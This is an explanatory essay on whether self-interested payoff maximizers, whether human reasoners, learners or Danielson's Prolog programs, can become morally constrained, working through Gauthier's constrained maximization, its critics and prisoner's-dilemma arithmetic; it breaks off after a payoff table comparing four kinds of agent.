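# Can learning agents that begin as payoff maximizers become morally constrained?

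## What would it mean for a payoff maximizer to become morally constrained?

A payoff maximizer is an agent that always chooses the action it expects to bring it the most of what it values. Economists and game theorists have long used such agents to model rational choice. Moral rules can conflict with maximizing payoff, because following them sometimes leaves the agent worse off. For example, a borrower who repays a loan that nobody recorded ends up with less money than one who keeps quiet. Philosophers since Plato have tried to show that even purely self-interested people have reason to be just. Gregory Kavka named this effort the Reconciliation Project, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) recounts.

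A newer version of the problem is whether reflection or experience could turn an agent that cares only about its own payoff into one that refrains from doing wrong even when it would profit. In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a clear-headed maximizer would choose to change in this way. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who followed Gauthier's lead, tested the idea by writing computer programs that played games, and researchers have since trained artificial learners on the same games.

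The payoff need not be money or pleasure. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) counts as an egoist anyone who maximizes a value of their own that has no necessary link with the interests of others. This includes a collector who cares above all about rare stamps, and a parent who wants only a child's success, as long as that desire does not simply follow whatever the child wants. Since the habit of maximizing is what makes someone an egoist in this sense, becoming morally constrained would mean giving up that habit.

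### The Foole and the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two people exchange promises and the first keeps hers. The second already has everything she stood to gain from the deal, so why should she keep her own promise? Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole raise this question in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), titled *Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition. The name comes from a psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God. *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg, 2010) points out that Hobbes was paraphrasing this line. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that everybody calls it unjust to break one. He doubts only that injustice is always against reason, if reason directs each of us to our own good. He presses this doubt especially when the prize is so large that the winner need no longer fear other people's blame or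 power.

Game theorists study the Foole's problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the two players Claudia and Laura. Each chooses once whether to cooperate (keep the promise) or defect (break it), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell of the table is Claudia's payoff and the second is Laura's.

| | Laura cooperates | Laura defects |
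|---|---|---|
| **Claudia cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Claudia defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Laura cooperates, Claudia gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Laura defects, Claudia gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Whatever Laura does, defecting gives Claudia one more point and lowers Laura's payoff by two. Laura faces the same payoffs, so two maximizers will both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the same structure to describe two soldiers at their mortars. Each does best by running while the other holds off the enemy, but if both run, the enemy captures both.

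The Foole is in the position Laura would be in if Claudia moved first and had already cooperated. Laura would then get 3 for breaking her promise and 2 for keeping it, so a maximizer would break it. But if Claudia suspects that Laura thinks this way, she expects 0 from keeping her own promise and 1 from breaking it, so she breaks it before Laura has a chance to cheat. Laura then gets 1 instead of the 2 she would have got if she were known to keep her promises.

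Hobbes answered the Foole by appealing to self-interest, as the Foole himself had. He argued that we should judge an act by what the person doing it could foresee, not by a lucky outcome. Nobody survives alone in a state of war, so everyone needs confederates, and they will not accept a man who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive them, except by mistake, which a sensible man would not rely on for his safety. This may be good advice, but a Foole who took it would have changed only his estimate of what he gains by cheating. He would keep his covenants for the same reason he once proposed to break them, and he would go back to breaking them as soon as he could do so undetected.

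### What counts as a constraint

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) responded to the Foole's challenge by defining two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximizer* makes each choice to get the highest payoff for itself. A *constrained maximizer* does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement when it expects the others to do theirs, even if cheating would pay more. In the one-shot dilemma, a constrained maximizer who expects Laura to cooperate will cooperate too, accepting 2 when defecting would pay 3. Her cooperation is *conditional*, so she defects if she expects Laura to defect. Where she sees no prospect of joint benefit, she maximizes her own payoff. Gauthier's case for choosing to be such an agent depends on how other people treat those whose dispositions they can read.

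A moral constraint is a standing limit on the pursuit of one's own payoff that holds even when breaking it would increase that payoff. Gauthier distinguishes internal from external constraints to separate moral constraint from ordinary prudence. An agent making a choice has a set of options, assigns a value to each and then picks one. External constraints change the options or their values. A lock on the door removes an option. A fine of 2 points for every defection lowers the payoff from defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 1. A straightforward maximizer facing that fine will cooperate every time, even though nothing about her has changed. An internal constraint leaves the options and their values unchanged and operates after the agent has valued them but before she chooses. For example, she picks honesty even though she values it at 2 and cheating at 3.

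Guilt is harder to classify. Suppose Laura would feel so guilty after cheating Claudia that it took 1.5 points off her payoff. Cheating would then bring her only 1.5 points, less than the 2 she gets by keeping her word, so she would keep it even if she maximized strictly. Philosophers from Plato to Henry Sidgwick have answered the Foole in a similar way, by pointing to goods that people lose simply by doing wrong. Many people would call someone who cannot bear to cheat a clear example of a moral person, but by Gauthier's definition she is a maximizer with unusual payoffs. The disagreement is partly about whether to count guilt as part of her payoff or as part of what stops her from pursuing it. This matters to anyone who builds or trains an agent, because adding a term to what the agent maximizes is a different job from teaching it to stop maximizing.

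Gauthier adds that internal constraint is necessary but not sufficient for morality. A man who never steps on the cracks in the pavement, even when avoiding them is against his interests, has a kind of internal constraint, but no one would call it moral. Gauthier ties morality to cooperation for mutual benefit. He expects this basis to support truth-telling, promise-keeping and gratitude, but not all of traditional morality.

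### Why tit-for-tat is not enough

An obvious reply to the Foole is that people meet again. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs submitted by experts played the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the data from the first tournament and found that the victory depended on the design of the contest, the measure of success and the particular payoffs. This is a reason not to assume that tit-for-tat is the best strategy everywhere, though it can still do well when players meet repeatedly.

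A little arithmetic brings the reason out. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that the same two players will meet for another. Against a tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation earns 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *w*). Steady defection earns 3 once and 1 in each later round, a total of 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *w* is one half or more. If *w* is 0.9, the totals are 20 for the cooperator and 12 for the defector. If *w* is 0.2, they are 2.5 and 3.25, and defection wins. (Defecting and cooperating by turns does no better than steady cooperation once *w* reaches one half.)

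In that calculation, the player who cooperates at 0.9 and defects at 0.2 is maximizing in both cases. For this reason, both Gauthier and Danielson deny that tit-for-tat in a repeated game amounts to moral constraint. The player is still maximizing, but over a longer period, and the other player's readiness to retaliate makes defection worth less, as a fine would. Gauthier accordingly says that his own argument does not rest on reputation or future dealings. He intends it to cover a person who knows that she will face such a conflict only once in her life.

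Straightforward and constrained maximizers behave differently in the last round. Suppose both players know that the tenth round is the last. A straightforward maximizer defects in it because the other player will have no chance to retaliate. If both players foresee this, neither has any goodwill to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. A constrained maximizer who believes her partner is one too cooperates in all ten rounds. An observer who saw only the middle of a long game could not tell the two agents apart.

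Danielson's own use of "moral" changed. Danielson (1986), in *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT*, found it remarkable that egoists should choose "such an equitable moral rule". He then used "ethical" for an agent's highest principle and "moral" for the lower-level rules that the principle recommends, so an egoist could hold a moral rule for egoistic reasons. The same article quotes a remark by Anatol Rapoport, the strategy's best-known champion (not the Rapoport of the 2015 reanalysis), that tit-for-tat may succeed merely as a "simple reinforcement schedule". By 1992, in his book *Artificial Morality*, Danielson also required a moral agent to restrain its own pursuit of gain. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality*, which surveys the research field of the same name, says that in this early work, ethics was expected to produce cooperation in a dilemma played only once,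 which standard game theory holds to be impossible for rational players.

### Behaviour, disposition and motive

People disagree about tit-for-tat partly because they use the word "moral" to describe an agent's behavior, its dispositions and its reasons for acting. An agent that starts as a payoff maximizer might become moral in any one of these senses without the other two.

A payoff maximizer might acquire *behaviour that matches a moral rule*. A trader who never cheats regular customers has it, whatever the trader is thinking, and so does a simple program that plays tit-for-tat. Counting how often an agent's acts conform to the rule is enough to test for it.

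A payoff maximizer might acquire *a stable disposition to follow the rule*, even when breaking it would bring a higher payoff. Counting its acts in ordinary conditions can't show whether it has this disposition. One has to look at cases such as the final round of a repeated game, an encounter with an anonymous stranger, or an unguarded till. Gauthier's constrained maximizer has such a disposition, but she may have adopted it because it raises her overall payoff, and she might drop it if it stopped doing so.

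Or it might acquire *a motive that no longer depends on payoff*. An agent with this motive would keep following the rule even after learning that the disposition to follow it now lowered its payoff, say because the agent had moved to a place where nobody rewards honest people with trust.

Hobbes saw part of this. In the same chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that just actions earn a man only the name of "guiltless", and that a just man is one who takes care that all his actions are just. A man who refrains from wrong out of fear remains unrighteous, since "his will is not framed by the justice, but by the apparent benefit". Yet Hobbes's own answer to the Foole appeals to apparent benefit throughout.

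Gauthier is concerned with an agent's disposition. He says that when an egoist becomes a cooperator, what she chooses is decisive, not why she chooses it, so she may give up selfishness for a selfish reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the philosopher Anita Superson objects that Gauthier addresses the sceptic who asks "why should I be moral?" but not the one who thinks it is enough to act morally without any moral motive. Her objection matters here because the answer to whether a maximizer can become morally constrained could well be yes for behaviour, yes under some conditions for disposition, and different again for motive. Evidence of moral constraint in an agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to establish it in the agent's disposition, and evidence about disposition is not enough to establish it in motive.

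### Reasoning, learning and selection

An agent, or a line of agents, could become morally constrained by more than one route. Gauthier's route is *reasoning*. The agent compares whole dispositions in advance and adopts the one that would serve it best. It needs no experience of cooperation, but it does need the foresight to make the comparison and some means of binding itself to the result. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* notes that Gauthier, who was interested in what agents ought to do, never specified how they would bind themselves, and that critics have doubted this part of his programme most.

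*Learning* requires much less understanding. A learner has a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it can tell apart. On each trial it meets a situation, acts on the policy and receives a payoff. It then updates, adjusting the policy to make acts that earned high payoffs more likely. A *payoff learner* updates only on the payoffs it receives itself. If it plays the one-shot dilemma with a stream of strangers it cannot tell apart, its whole policy is a single number, the probability that it cooperates. If half of the strangers cooperate, cooperating earns it 1 on average and defecting earns it 2. Its probability of cooperating will therefore drift towards zero, even though it has never seen the table of payoffs and could not explain what a promise is. If it instead has a regular partner and remembers that partner's last move, its policy can include a rule like tit-for-tat.

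In *selection*, no individual has to change. Agents inherit their policies, and those with higher payoffs leave more copies. Suppose that six in ten members of a population always cooperate, that the others always defect, and that they meet at random and only once. Cooperators average 1.2 points and defectors 2.2, so defectors multiply. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* explains that, in general, natural selection works against cooperation unless some structure in the interaction favours it, such as repeated meetings between the same individuals. Where such a structure exists, a population that began as maximizers could come to contain constrained agents, but those agents would have been born constrained.

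People who write on the subject often move between these routes. Gauthier claimed that a population of constrained maximizers would be rationally stable, and he compared this with the biologist Robert Trivers's claim that a population of reciprocal altruists, animals that help those who help them, would be genetically stable. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* goes further and reports that evolution generally selects what rationality prescribes. If this always held, a result about any one route would apply to the others. One reason to expect it to fail for learners is that a reasoner can evaluate a disposition it has never tried, whereas a payoff learner has only the payoffs from its own trials. If it never meets a partner who answers restraint with restraint, it will never receive a payoff that favours restraint, however good Gauthier's argument may be.

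## Can a maximizer reason its way into constraint?

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier imagines a straightforward maximizer who decides, before she deals with anyone, what sort of chooser to be. She compares the payoff she could expect as a straightforward maximizer with what she could expect as a constrained one. If the constrained payoff is higher, a maximizer has a reason to stop maximizing.

Gauthier used no moral premises in this argument. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, he contrasts his project with that of John Rawls, who used principles of rational choice to construct a theory of justice. Gauthier wanted moral theory to be part of the theory of rational choice itself.

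His argument depends on the difference between individual and joint strategies. An individual strategy covers one person's actions, while a joint strategy assigns actions to everyone, as when hunters divide up the work of a hunt. A straightforward maximizer picks the individual strategy that is her best reply to what she expects the others to do, whereas a constrained maximizer looks for a joint strategy that would benefit everyone. On this view, the Foole who makes an agreement while planning to break it never adopted the joint strategy.

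The terms of the joint strategy matter too. If Laura would join any arrangement that left her slightly better off than no cooperation, people who knew this would offer her slightly more than the 1 she gets without cooperating and keep the rest. Gauthier therefore counts as constrained maximizers only those who hold out for terms that are nearly fair and nearly optimal. Under his standard of fairness, minimax relative concession, each party's concession is the share of her possible gain from cooperating that she gives up, and fair terms make the largest concession as small as possible. For two equally placed players in the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual cooperation. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that one could reject this standard and still accept that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate on fair terms.

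### When everyone can see everyone's disposition

To simplify the arithmetic, we divide the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by three. Cheating a cooperator then yields 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being cheated 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Laura might first assume that constrained maximizers will cooperate with her whatever she is like. If they make up half the population, she expects a payoff of 2/3 as a straightforward maximizer, because she gets a payoff of 1 half the time and 1/3 the other half, but only 1/2 as a constrained maximizer. Straightforward maximization would also have the higher expected payoff if constrained maximizers made up any other share *r* of the population above zero.

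Gauthier rejects the assumption. Because constrained maximizers cooperate conditionally, how they treat Laura depends on her disposition. Suppose that everyone is *transparent*, so that others can read their dispositions with certainty. Then nobody will cooperate with Laura while she remains a straightforward maximizer, and she will get 1/3 from every encounter. If she becomes a constrained maximizer, she will get 2/3 from others of her kind and 1/3 from everybody else, an average of 1/3 + *r*/3, or 1/2 in the half-and-half population. The change therefore benefits her if there are any other constrained maximizers to meet, and otherwise leaves her payoff the same.

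As McClennen explains, constrained maximizers benefit from the opportunities their disposition opens to them. Laura gets to deal with people who would otherwise have shut her out. Her disposition doesn't help her choose better once she is in an encounter, because if Claudia is going to cooperate, Laura would still get more by defecting.

### When people can only partly see

Derek Parfit, a philosopher who became one of Gauthier's most persistent critics, saw that because nobody is transparent, it would be better still for Laura to appear trustworthy while remaining a maximizer. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Gauthier developed his idea of *translucency* in response to Parfit. Translucent people can judge one another's dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

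The calculation depends on two more probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognize her and be cheated.

A constrained maximizer starts from the 1/3 she would get without cooperation. With chance *rp* she meets another constrained maximizer and they recognize each other, which adds 1/3. With chance (1 − *r*)*q* she meets a straightforward maximizer and trusts her by mistake, which costs her the 1/3 she started with. A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1/3. With chance *rq* she meets a constrained maximizer whom she can cheat, which adds 2/3. The two expected payoffs are therefore:

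- constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

Constraint pays better if *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or in other words if

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

This is a special case of the inequality that Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, quotes from Gauthier. If *u′* is the payoff without cooperation and *u″* the payoff from mutual cooperation, the general condition is

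*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating, and equals 2 with our payoffs. The second term reflects the losses that constrained maximizers suffer from cheats, and grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Suppose people are fairly good judges of character, so that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. The table gives the expected payoffs for different populations.

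| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | no ratio is high enough | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Constraint yields a higher payoff than maximizing only when more than a third of the population is already constrained. A lone convert among maximizers does worse than they do, because she has nobody to cooperate with and sometimes trusts a cheat. This seriously limits the argument, which gives a maximizer a reason to become constrained only if enough others already are.

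Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single agent entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, Laura can't take the value of *r* as given, because it depends on the choices of people who are trying to predict hers. In the example above, everyone has reason to choose constraint if they all expect more than a third of the others to choose it, and nobody does if they all expect fewer. Either expectation would prove correct, and the maximizer's reasoning gives her no basis for choosing between them.

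Franssen also accounts for a case Gauthier ignores, in which one constrained maximizer mistakes another for a cheat and defects against her. With our payoffs, this omission does not weaken Gauthier's argument. When such a mistake happens, one of the pair gets 1 and the other 0, an average of 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 each would get if they both defected.

Gauthier thought people could improve the odds by learning to tell sincere people from insincere ones. In the passages Esmaeili quotes, he says that constraint does not benefit someone who never learns this, and that her real irrationality is her failure to learn. But a maximizer has as much reason to get better at faking sincerity. If *p* stays at 0.8 while *q* rises to 0.4, *p*/*q* falls to 2, and constraint no longer has the higher expected payoff, even in a population where everyone else is constrained. Cooperators can respond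 by sharing what they know. Spiekermann (2007), in *Translucency, assortation, and information pooling*, modelled groups facing one-shot dilemmas and found that even weak translucency is enough if cooperators pool their information and can deal mainly with one another.

Constrained maximizers can't always exclude unconstrained ones. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who have all agreed not to take steroids. One of them suspects that a single competitor will break the agreement. He can't take steroids against that competitor alone, so protecting himself would mean cheating everyone who kept the agreement. Taxes raise the same problem, because it is hard to stop a tax evader from using the roads. Gauthier's theory depends on constrained maximizers being able to exclude the others, but Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says little about how they would do it or what it would cost.

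### Dilemmas in which constrained maximizers fail

Even people who recognize one another perfectly may not cooperate. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel applied Gauthier's definition of a constrained maximizer literally to a range of games. One difficulty arises in what he called stretched dilemmas. If the reward for cheating a cooperator is raised from the original 3 to 5, defection is still each player's best reply to anything the other does. But the players could now toss a coin to decide who cheats the other, and each would expect 2.5, more than the 2 they get from mutual cooperation. Constrained maximizers commit themselves only to nearly optimal arrangements, so mutual cooperation may no longer qualify. If they have no coin that both can see, they can't carry out the better plan either, and they may end up defecting for 1 each.

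Gauthier replied to Sobel in correspondence that lacking a shared coin should not deprive people of the benefits they could get without one. Sobel sketched changes to the definition that would reduce the problem, but warned that each would have drawbacks.

Sobel also found that constrained maximizers may be unable to decide what to do. If Laura will cooperate provided Claudia does, and Claudia will cooperate provided Laura does, these conditions don't determine whether either will cooperate. A similar problem arises when two joint arrangements are equally good. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* recounts such a case, which Gauthier discussed in 1975. In 1910 a woman is travelling from Leicester to meet a friend in London. She has told him when her train gets in, but two trains arrive at that time, at different stations. Gauthier proposed that both friends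 would know that one railway company ran more trains on the route, so its station would stand out.

Sugden thinks Gauthier should have applied constrained maximization to such problems too. His example is two footballers who must move the ball without time to talk. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring, and if both go right, an 11 per cent chance. If they go different ways, they have no chance. A player who asks "what should I do, given what he will do?" can't answer until he knows what his teammate will do, and his teammate has the same problem. If each asks "what should *we* do?", both go right. Sugden calls this *team reasoning* and reads constrained maximization as a version of it, in which people reason as a team because each of them benefits. This would settle what constrained maximizers do when they meet, but it would not give a straightforward maximizer a reason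 to ask what "we" should do when she could cheat someone who does.

### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Suppose that being disposed to constraint yields the higher expected payoff, and that Laura has acquired this disposition. Claudia has kept her promise, and Laura could now break her own in secret. Gauthier argues that it is still rational for Laura to keep it, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. He therefore applies the test of maximizing payoff to dispositions rather than to individual acts.

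Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it may be rational to acquire such a disposition but denies that it must then be rational to act on it. In his example, two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes someone who ignores all threats, so that there is little point in threatening him. In a momentary lapse, the first still threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. Refusing is rational by Gauthier's test, because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. Gauthier accepted this conclusion in *Morals by Agreement*.

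Gauthier later retreated, saying that an agent need not stick to a disposition once she learns that acquiring it has made her life go worse. Parfit changed the example in response. In the new version, the disposition has already saved the man's life once, so he has gained on the whole by acquiring it, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised test still favours refusing the coconut and dying minutes before the rescue.

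Parfit thinks the natural fix is to count an act as rational only if having the disposition behind it is in the agent's interest *at the time she acts*. This deals with the coconut, but Gauthier could no longer show that it is rational to keep a promise once the other party has done her part, which is what he most wanted to show. Being trustworthy helps Laura while she is negotiating with Claudia. Once Claudia has done her part, and if Laura has no other deal in progress, Laura would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break her promise.

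Parfit's other main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Gauthier agreed that taking the drug was rational, and added that the man's crazy acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that threats would not work. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, the man burns manuscripts he wants to preserve, which achieves nothing. Since these acts come from an advantageous disposition, Gauthier has to call them rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

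Gauthier offered a further defence in a debate with the philosopher David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy, we can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts that follow are unwelcome side effects. Laura needs to be trustworthy to get Claudia's cooperation, but she already has it by the time she keeps her promise.

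Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view of rationality will do better than people who accept the standard one. Parfit replies that even if they do, this does not make the view true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that acting rationally requires being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, people would benefit from holding that belief, but it would still be false.

I think Parfit's objection is sound, and that it counts against the idea that *reasoning* could keep a maximizer constrained. If Laura thinks clearly when she could cheat, the standard that led her to adopt the disposition now gives her a reason to set it aside. The objection still leaves open that a maximizer could become constrained, since Parfit allows that she might have excellent reasons to make herself so.

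### A mechanism or a new preference?

MacIntosh (1989) argues in *Two Gauthiers?* that cooperation can't be rational, voluntary and constrained all at once, as Gauthier wants it to be. The disposition to cooperate might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes Laura cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Her cooperation would then be constrained, but it would be neither voluntary nor rational by Gauthier's definition, on which a rational choice satisfies the agent's present preferences as fully as possible. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. Laura would then cooperate voluntarily and rationally, but nothing would be constraining her, because she would be doing what she most wanted to do.

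If the disposition is a mechanism, Laura also has a reason to get rid of it. Suppose she moves second, after Claudia has cooperated. Laura no longer needs the disposition to secure Claudia's cooperation, so a maximizer who could drop it would do so and defect. Claudia would foresee this and cooperate only if Laura's disposition was permanent. Laura would therefore want a permanent disposition when she chooses one, but MacIntosh argues that this doesn't make her later acts rational. She has arranged for herself to behave irrationally, and when she has to choose between cooperating and defecting, she should be trying hard to escape the disposition.

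MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to revise her preferences. With the earlier payoffs of 3 for cheating and 2 for mutual cooperation, suppose Laura comes to value cooperating with a like-minded partner, for its own sake, at an extra 1.5. She now maximizes by cooperating, which is worth 3.5 to her. Her original preferences gave her a reason to make the change, since it gets her 2 from Claudia instead of 1. Once she has changed, she has a reason to cooperate and none to change back. The change also protects her from exploitation, because she wants to cooperate only with people who have the same preference. And since her choice depends on Claudia's preference rather than Claudia's choice, neither has to wait for the other to decide.

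This is the most convincing account of how a maximizer's reasoning could lead to stable cooperation. It also makes Gauthier's constrained maximizer much like the woman whose guilt outweighs the profits of cheating. It works only for agents who can acquire the preference. MacIntosh says that those who can't would need the mechanism, and would cooperate irrationally.

Critics have accused Gauthier of contradicting the logic of game theory, in which payoffs may already reflect what a player would choose in the game. Sugden takes a payoff to measure only what a player would prefer if she were choosing between outcomes on her own. On this reading, Laura could, without contradiction, rank cheating Claudia above mutual cooperation and still choose to cooperate when she plays the game with her. Whether that choice is rational remains open.

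### Resolute choice and Gauthier's later view

Edward McClennen tried to explain how someone could keep an agreement without a compulsion or a new taste for cooperating. A *resolute* chooser settles on a plan and, when the time comes, prefers to carry it out because it is the plan she settled on. Without the plan, she might have preferred a different option. McClennen said that she never acts against her preferences among the actions open to her, so calling her a constrained maximizer may be misleading. She does fail to maximize her preferences over outcomes considered separately from the plan. Most theorists regard preferences that shift with context as irrational, but McClennen suggested that in some situations they are useful and hence rational.

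MacIntosh objects that a resolution leaves the underlying conflict in place. If a prisoner still wants above all to spend less time in jail, why should he keep a resolution that lengthens his sentence? McClennen can answer that the prisoner's preferences among his actions have changed, even though he still prefers a shorter sentence. But Parfit rejects the step from "useful" to "rational." Resolute choice describes an agent who could willingly keep a promise that lowers their payoff, but it gives a maximizer who lacks such resolve no new reason to follow through after Claudia has done her part.

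Gauthier moved toward McClennen's view. Uzan-Milofsky reports that by 1993 he had abandoned several key points of *Morals by Agreement* and begun to work with the idea of resoluteness. He also came to think that a theory of cooperation should start not from the prisoner's dilemma but from an *assurance game*, in which each person prefers to cooperate if the others will. This makes the task easier, because although Laura still needs to be confident that Claudia will cooperate, once she is, she has no temptation to cheat.

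He went further in "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 essay looking back on the book. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation* quotes him as calling the orthodox maximizing theory "mistaken" and saying that a theory based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation should replace it. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since both players would do better by cooperating. But cheating a cooperator is, because any change that helped the victim would hurt the cheat, so the theory also needs the idea of cooperation to rule out cheating.

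With this change Gauthier avoids many of the problems that Parfit and MacIntosh raised. If rational people aim at cooperation from the start, he no longer has to explain how an act that fails to maximize can be rational because it comes from a disposition that maximizes. But he also gives up his original argument from 1986, which offered the maximizer a reason she could accept by her own standard. In 2013 he says that standard is wrong, and her own payoffs give her no reason to change it.

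### How would a maximizer acquire the disposition?

Even if all these objections failed and a maximizer concluded that she would be better off constrained, she would still have to become constrained. Concluding that it would be useful to speak Chinese does not enable anyone to speak it. Gauthier does mention upbringing, and in a passage that MacIntosh quotes, he expects society to cultivate people's feelings so that they feel guilty when they behave as straightforward maximizers. But he treats such feelings as a support for cooperation and deliberately leaves them out of his argument for it.

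Joseph Heath points out this gap in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*. He also argues that translucency requires more than Gauthier admits. Laura and Claudia must each be able to detect the other's disposition, and each must also know how good the other is at detecting dispositions, know that the other knows this, and so on. Otherwise Laura can't tell whether Claudia will trust her.

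Heath's repair does without a special disposition. He puts the players in a repeated game where they can observe what others have done and everyone goes back to defecting once somebody cheats. His standard maximizer then becomes a conditional cooperator, who defects only when doing so will not make others less likely to cooperate. Gauthier had argued that cooperation based on external constraints wastes resources on enforcement. Heath replies that this threat uses no resources, because rational players never give anyone reason to carry it out.

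For two players who keep meeting, the calculation is the same as for tit-for-tat and has the same limits. Heath acknowledges that cooperation fails in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, and notes that much depends on what players can observe. If they received their winnings in sealed envelopes and learned only the total, the game would be very different. Heath has explained how players could come to cooperate while remaining maximizers, so they would still cheat if they could do it unobserved.

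Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, agrees that Gauthier never explains how agents internalize the disposition, and looks for a social explanation. People who interact repeatedly develop conventions, and once a convention exists, those who follow it do better in the long run than those who don't. Conventions also spread information about who can be trusted, so people need not rely on reading faces. Chiotis describes this as an evolutionary process in which people's behaviour and their social institutions shape each other, across large populations and over long periods.

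This suggests an answer to the problem of the lone convert. Nobody has to be the first to adopt constraint at a loss if the habit of cooperating grows out of dealings that already benefit each agent. A convention might bring more than a third of a population to cooperate, and constraint could then be the better choice for everyone else by Gauthier's calculation. Chiotis also expects the most efficient conventions to prevail where information flows freely. That is less certain, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which people's willingness to punish violations can stabilize almost any norm, good or bad.

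In Chiotis's account, as in Heath's, agents behave morally while still maximizing, because conventions reward moral behaviour. Neither describes how a maximizer would come to keep a promise when she will be tempted only once and nobody will ever find out if she breaks it, which is the case Gauthier cared about most. Danielson approached this missing process more directly by writing the disposition into a program.

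## What happened when constrained agents were built and tested?

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson replaced Gauthier's imagined agents with short computer programs and had them play games against one another. He made them selfish to test the hardest case, not because he thought people are selfish. According to the publisher's summary, his moral robots did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games like the prisoner's dilemma.

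Danielson wrote the players in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states premises and the computer derives what follows from them. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, the legal philosopher Philipps (1994) explains that the game differed from the usual one because each program could read the other's strategy and so predict its move, and because the two met only once, so neither could retaliate later. In Gauthier's calculation, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, because cooperators always recognize each other and cheats never fool them.

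This setup removes some of the problems Gauthier's critics raised. A program can't fake its disposition if the code it shows is the code it runs. It also can't drop its disposition once its partner has cooperated, as Parfit thought a clear-thinking Laura would, because it has no standard apart from the rule it follows. Danielson could therefore ask which dispositions get the highest payoffs when every player can read them.

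### Four kinds of agent

An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates with everyone, and a *defector* never cooperates. A *conditional cooperator*, the program version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any agent that will cooperate with it. Danielson added the *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only with agents that will cooperate if it does and defect if it doesn't.

Philipps compares a conditionally cooperative merchant, who charges every customer a fair price, with a reciprocally cooperative one, who overcharges customers unless they bargain for a fair price.

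Each row of the table shows one agent's payoffs against the agents listed along the top. The agent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. The last column is its average payoff if it meets all four kinds equally often. These figures follow from the agents' rules and are not Danielson's tournament scores.

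| | Unconditional | Conditional | Reciprocal | Defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Conditional** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| **Reciprocal** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

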